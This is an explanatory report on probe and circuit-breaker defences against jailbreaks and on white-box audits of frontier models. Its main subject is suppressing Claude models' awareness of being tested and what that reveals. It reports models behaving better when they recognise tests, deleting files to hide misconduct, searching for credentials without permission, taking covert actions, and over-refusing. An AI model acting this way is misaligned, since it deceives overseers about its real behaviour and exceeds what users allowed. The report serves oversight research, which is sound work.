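A developer can also leave the hidden states unchanged and only monitor them. Zou and colleagues trained probes to distinguish the hidden states of harmful replies from those of harmless ones, and stopped the model as soon as a probe flagged any token. They used a linear probe and a slightly larger one, a small neural network, and set the thresholds so that each refused about as many harmless requests as circuit breakers did. The table gives the average attack success over four attacks and unmodified requests:

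| Model | No defence | Linear probe | Small neural network | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.6% | 9.0% | 6.8% | 3.1% |

The probes provided most of the benefit of circuit breakers without changing the model. They can work even after the model has failed to refuse, because its hidden states still differ between harmful and harmless text partway through a reply, as *Any-Depth Alignment* also found.

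Checking every token also gives a probe more chances to raise a false alarm. If a probe wrongly flagged one token in 10,000, and its mistakes were independent, it would interrupt about 5% of harmless 500-token replies. Developers therefore have to set a very strict threshold or require several flagged tokens before stopping the model. A probe adds little computation because the model already produces the hidden states, but like other filters, it protects only hosted models.

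The attackers in this experiment did not know about the probes, and Zou and colleagues warn that an attacker who did could optimise against them. Several defences of both kinds have performed worse in later adaptive tests, in which the attacker takes the defence into account. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) concluded that the reported robustness of circuit breakers to embedding attacks may be overestimated, and filters that flag improbable text stop only attackers who don't adapt. A low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is therefore best read as the most favourable estimate of how well a defence works.

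### How the defences compare

The results below are for Llama 3 8B unless the table names another model. They come from different tests, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Defence | Tested against | Effect on harmless requests | Effect on ability | Further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent adversarial training | Jailbreaks, harmful reply openings, backdoors, removal of a refusal direction | Answers 99.8% on one test, but 60% on XSTest (98% before) | MMLU falls from 63.8% to 61.3% | Slows the return of unlearned knowledge |
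| Low-rank version, Llama 3.1 8B | Suffixes against text classifiers | Not applicable | Accuracy stays at 98% | No evidence |
| Circuit breakers | Nine attacks, including two on hidden states or embeddings | Refusals rise from 2.2% to 6.2% on WildChat | MT-Bench falls from 8.05 to 8.00 | No evidence |
| Training without one refusal direction (DeepRefusal) | Six jailbreaks, removal of a refusal direction | Answers 70% on XSTest (98% before) | MT-Bench falls from 6.4 to 5.5 | No evidence |
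| Fail-closed training | The same, plus repeated attempts and harmful reply openings | Answers 92% on XSTest (98% before) | MT-Bench falls from 6.4 to 6.1 | No evidence |
| Sparse-autoencoder steering, four models | Thirteen jailbreaks | Not measured separately | Instruction following falls as safety rises | Users with the weights can omit it |
| Steering towards refusal, multimodal models | Unsafe images, video jailbreaks | Severe over-refusal without the correction | Little loss reported | Users with the weights can omit it |
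| Hidden-state probes | Four attacks that ignored the probe | Refusals rise from 2.2% to 6.2% on WildChat | None, unless the probe interrupts | Users with the weights can omit it |

The same starting model has an MT-Bench score of 8.05 in one row and 6.4 in others because the two sets of scores come from different judges.

### Does the protection survive further training?

The last column matters most for open-weight models, and it is nearly empty. The only direct evidence comes from Sheshadri and colleagues, who used two unlearning methods to suppress hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge in Zephyr 7B, with and without latent adversarial training. They then trained each model up to 20 times on the same two examples of the suppressed material.

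This tiny amount of training recovered, on average, 74.7% of the lost accuracy in models without latent adversarial training and 59.9% in models with it. Latent adversarial training therefore made the knowledge only somewhat harder to restore. The experiment tested knowledge, and refusal could behave differently.

The fine-tuning experiments by Che and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues give little reason to expect refusal to last longer. In a related test, fail-closed training made it harder to remove refusal by deleting neurons. Most of the original models reached an attack success rate of 85% while losing less than 8% of their accuracy on ordinary tasks, whereas the models given this training lost about 19% before reaching that rate. But deleting neurons can't teach a model to comply, as fine-tuning can.

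None of these methods limits how far someone with the weights can retrain the model. Data filtering and modular pretraining at least force an attacker to supply the missing knowledge, whereas an attacker can retrain a model that has the knowledge but was trained to refuse using only examples of compliance.

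## What have developers and auditors learned from the internals of frontier models?

Researchers have tried nearly all of these attacks and defences on open models with fewer than 100 billion parameters. The strongest models are closed, so only their developers and any auditors they choose can read the hidden states. Outsiders learn about them mainly from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, includes a white-box investigation that the company called an initial effort, and later cards extend that work.

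Most of these experiments test whether a model misbehaves when it works with some independence, for example by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Few involve requests for dangerous information. Researchers have most closely studied whether a model behaves well in tests of misbehaviour partly because it recognises them as tests.

### Why recognising a test matters

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo could not rule out that the model's low deception rates came partly from awareness of being tested. "Awareness" here means only that the model's words or hidden states distinguish tests from real use.

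Suppose a model recognises a test with probability q, misbehaves at rate a when it does and at rate b when it doesn't. Then

measured rate = q × a + (1 − q) × b

If a model recognizes 80% of test prompts as tests, never misbehaves on those, and misbehaves on 10% of the rest, the measured rate of misbehavior will be 2%. In real use, where nothing looks like a test, the rate would be 10%.

An evaluator with black-box access can count how often a model mentions being tested, but not how often it recognises a test without mentioning it. A developer with access to the model's internals can suppress its representation of being tested and run the test again. If misconduct rises, the model's good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test. If it doesn't, either the behaviour didn't depend on recognition or the intervention missed the relevant representation.

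### Suppressing the signal in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic compared versions of the model from different stages of post-training and found four sparse-autoencoder features that had become more active on tests of misconduct, including one for "fake or suspicious content" and one for fiction. It added six related features and four vectors computed from pairs of prompts, such as one that introduces a fictional scenario and one that introduces a real scenario. It steered against each of these 14 vectors at every token.

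| Test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Replies that mention a test, unaltered model | Misconduct, unaltered model | Misconduct with test awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting scenarios (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In one tempting scenario, a compliance scan is about to expose the model's misconduct, and a maintenance window lets it delete the files without leaving a record. The unaltered model refused to delete them, but with one of the vectors suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted them.

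All 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often, but only some increased misconduct. As a control, the researchers steered against ten random features of the same length as the chosen ones. None of the random features produced any misconduct on the 100 prompts, so general disruption of the model is unlikely to explain the 8–9% misconduct rate. The control is less informative about the four prompt-pair vectors, whose lengths varied. The 8–9% is also the highest of 14 results, and Anthropic adjusted the steering strength to get the largest effects that left the replies coherent.

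The sabotage result is much weaker because it rests on one or a few replies out of 50. A model that misbehaves on 4% of such prompts would still have about a 13% chance of passing all 50. The financial test showed no effect.

Even with its test awareness suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, did without any intervention. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the tempting scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage tests. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to suppression and sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4. Anthropic infers that some of the improvement during training came from the model recognising tests, and that the rest was genuine.

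The researchers also checked whether the features matter when nobody manipulates them. In 1,000 replies from the earlier version, the features predicted misconduct only slightly better than chance among replies that did not mention a test. So although manipulating the features can change behaviour, they explain little of its ordinary variation.

Anthropic gives several reasons for caution. A vector might combine test awareness with something about ethics, although the prompt pairs never mention good or bad conduct. Steering might also have damaged the model's reasoning, since the altered model deleted files without its usual deliberation beforehand. And the results don't imply that the model was deceiving its testers, because noticing a test could remind it of its principles.

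### Recognition that the model doesn't mention

Anthropic ran similar experiments on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. For Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, Anthropic also measured how often the model recognised a test without mentioning it. The researchers used an activation verbaliser, which describes a hidden state in sentences, whereas the Jacobian lens gives only single words. They applied it just before each reply in automated audits, where another model plays out a scenario. They excluded audits containing any open mention of testing.

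They found signs of test awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives the breakdown as 6.5% unspoken and 0.8% spoken. A black-box evaluator would have missed most of these cases.

In 465 transcripts of real coding work inside the company, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed such signs, or roughly 0.3%. This gap makes test results hard to apply to real use. The audits involved higher stakes than ordinary coding, which may explain some of the gap, and Anthropic accepts that the model might also suspect a test in high-stakes real work. The percentages also depend on the method used to measure them. A probe computed from pairs of prompts agreed only weakly with the verbaliser.

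The suppression experiment used an early version of Mythos Preview and three vectors, for being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. Steering across all layers made the model's replies deteriorate if the strength exceeded roughly a tenth of a hidden state's typical length. The random control vectors came from pairs of harmless sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it.

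Suppression increased misconduct moderately. The largest increase was in cooperation with people trying to misuse the model, while the effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Even with suppression, the model misbehaved less than unaltered versions of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Safety scores in the scenarios that most often triggered unspoken awareness were not obviously different from those in the other scenarios.

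The effect on misuse has two plausible explanations, which Anthropic proposed after a similar result in Opus 4.6. The first, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, is that the model may be more likely to help with misuse in real use than in tests. The second is that the model may detect misuse partly by assessing whether a request is a test, which it would also do with real users. Cover stories for harmful requests and fictional tests both contain suspicious text, so a vector for suspicion could help the model detect both. The suppression results can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't show how active the same signal is when real users attempt misuse.

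Researchers can check whether suppressing test awareness brings out hidden behaviour by using models they have deliberately trained to behave differently in tests. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes building such models. Because researchers know in advance what the hidden behaviour is, they can tell whether the suppression has revealed it.

By June 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, and that the model mentioned tests significantly more often than its predecessors. The effects on behaviour had so far been modest. But as models recognise tests more often, researchers have fewer replies for comparison in which the model does not suspect a test. The final version of Sonnet 4.5 already produced too few of these for a reliable analysis, so Anthropic studied the earlier version.

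### Violations the model represents but commits anyway

In some jailbreaks, the harm signal stays intact but the model doesn't refuse. Anthropic saw something similar in Mythos Preview without any jailbreak. In one session, the model searched for login credentials it had no permission to use, and it continued while features for risky and security-sensitive actions were active. The evidence shows that the model represented the search as risky, but not that it represented it as wrong. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, still sometimes took reckless actions in pursuit of a user's goal while its internals represented them as transgressive.

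When researchers weakened one of these features, for "unsafe and risky code", the model stopped searching for credentials and did the task by ordinary means. When they strengthened it, the model also stopped searching, but because it flagged the task as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, a moderate increase in such a feature made misconduct more likely and a larger increase made refusal more likely. Anthropic suggests that these features represent both the action and its badness. Researchers who test only one steering strength could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about what a feature does.

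In another set of experiments, steering the model with vectors for calm, positive emotions reduced its written deliberation and increased destructive actions, such as deleting files that the user had not asked it to delete. Vectors for caution or perfectionism had the opposite effects. In transcripts without steering, positive-emotion activity was also higher than usual just before a destructive action.

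Even with complete access, Anthropic had less success explaining how post-training had changed the model's misconduct. The effects of individual features often shifted during training, so the researchers could not attribute a change in behaviour simply to a feature becoming more or less active. Searching the training data for key phrases from the behaviour sometimes explained more.

### Evidence from other developers

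Apollo Research and OpenAI also tested whether recognising a test makes a model behave better, by editing the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Removing reasoning about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such reasoning lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Both results support a causal link.

This experiment needed more than ordinary black-box access, but it edited text rather than hidden states, so it could not suppress recognition that the model never writes down. Apollo's examples of internal steering all come from Anthropic, and its article cites no internal analysis by Google DeepMind. Other developers may have run such analyses without publishing them.

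### The case for giving auditors white-box access

When a developer runs the experiment, chooses the vectors and writes the report, outsiders have to trust the reported result. Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that outside auditors need access to internals. A black-box test can find an input that causes a failure, but no finite number of queries can rule out others. Auditors with access to gradients can search for failures more efficiently, and those who can fine-tune the model can look for abilities that its training has hidden.

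Hidden states could also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If a classifier could not tell from the hidden states whether a user had revealed conservative or liberal views, the model's replies would be unlikely to depend on those views. In practice, one classifier's failure does not establish that the information is absent, as the Othello experiment showed.

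Casper and colleagues also call for "outside-the-box" access to training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. Auditors who know what a developer has already tested can test for other problems, and they can trace a failure to the decision that caused it. The researchers warn that a weak audit can do more harm than none if it persuades the public or a regulator that a model is safe.

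Later experiments have strengthened the case for white-box access, notably two that exposed problems ordinary tests had missed. In one, Che and colleagues attacked models by tampering with their internals. In the other, Anthropic suppressed a model's awareness that it was being tested.

### Security, trade secrets and unreliable tools

The most obvious objection to giving auditors more access is that it creates more ways for weights or commercial secrets to leak. Casper and colleagues propose that auditors run their analyses through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, or develop the analyses on a mock model first. Auditors who need unrestricted access could work on the developer's premises, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts and conflict-of-interest rules, already common in financial auditing, would add legal protection.

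These safeguards are difficult to build. An interface can leak a model without handing over its weights, because outsiders can reconstruct the weights from some combinations of weights and activations. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) notes that AI, unlike nuclear energy, has no widely recognised standards for secure outside evaluation. RUSI's *Secure third-party access to frontier AI* (2026), which drew on 39 experts, including some from frontier developers, sets out the risks of each type of access in a matrix. This makes it possible to reject one type of access without rejecting them all.

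*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) instead treats black-box access as the necessary minimum, because it carries less risk, works on any kind of model and shows how the system would behave in practice. A steered model, by contrast, is not the one customers use. But if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, black-box results may not show how it behaves in practice either, so the two kinds of evidence are most useful together.

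The tools are also immature. Astral Codex Ten describes how different teams mapped the same model's features and got different results, and how a feature that seemed to represent one concept could activate on unrelated text. Anthropic's methods sometimes give conflicting results. In one training session, the verbaliser's output suggested that Mythos Preview was reasoning about how a grader would judge it, but the sparse-autoencoder features showed no sign of this. Anthropic trusted the verbaliser because the signal persisted over many tokens, but did not test whether the reasoning affected the model's behaviour.

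Real incidents can still influence a developer's risk assessment more than any of these measurements. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### What outside evaluators could see by late 2026

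The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires adequate access for independent evaluators, with hidden states (activations), gradients and written reasoning among the examples, according to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Apollo applies that list to in-house evaluators and wants guidelines to specify what access external evaluators should get. The code allows exceptions, for instance when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts.

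In May 2026 Apollo proposed that outside evaluators should get the same kinds of access that a developer's own evaluators rely on, unless the developer can show they don't need it. Under the proposal, if a company suppresses a model's awareness of being tested in its own tests, outsiders should be able to do the same through a "steerable endpoint", an interface that returns replies from the steered model. Apollo, whose business is evaluating models, would benefit from such a rule, but it would also let outsiders check results like Anthropic's.

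Access to the finished model would still leave gaps. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) that tests shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. It wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. Anthropic had already given Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research employee-level access in 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Supporting External Safety Research* (2025).

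Anthropic and OpenAI both promised embedded evaluators in September 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun receiving employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six people got company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without approval, though Anthropic can require it to redact a few categories of information. Other evaluators have less freedom. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, for example, conducts narrower reviews and needs permission to publish.

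The reported terms leave unclear whether METR may read hidden states or compute gradients. Comparable tools could include both, since Anthropic's own assessments use white-box methods. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), employees may not share details of model architecture with METR. Raw hidden states would reveal some of those details, such as the number of layers and the number of values in each hidden state. Anthropic could avoid this by giving METR only probe scores or replies from a steered model, which would be enough to repeat a suppression experiment but not to design every new one.

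OpenAI's plans are less definite. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports only that OpenAI has promised a similar approach. An Illinois law will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).
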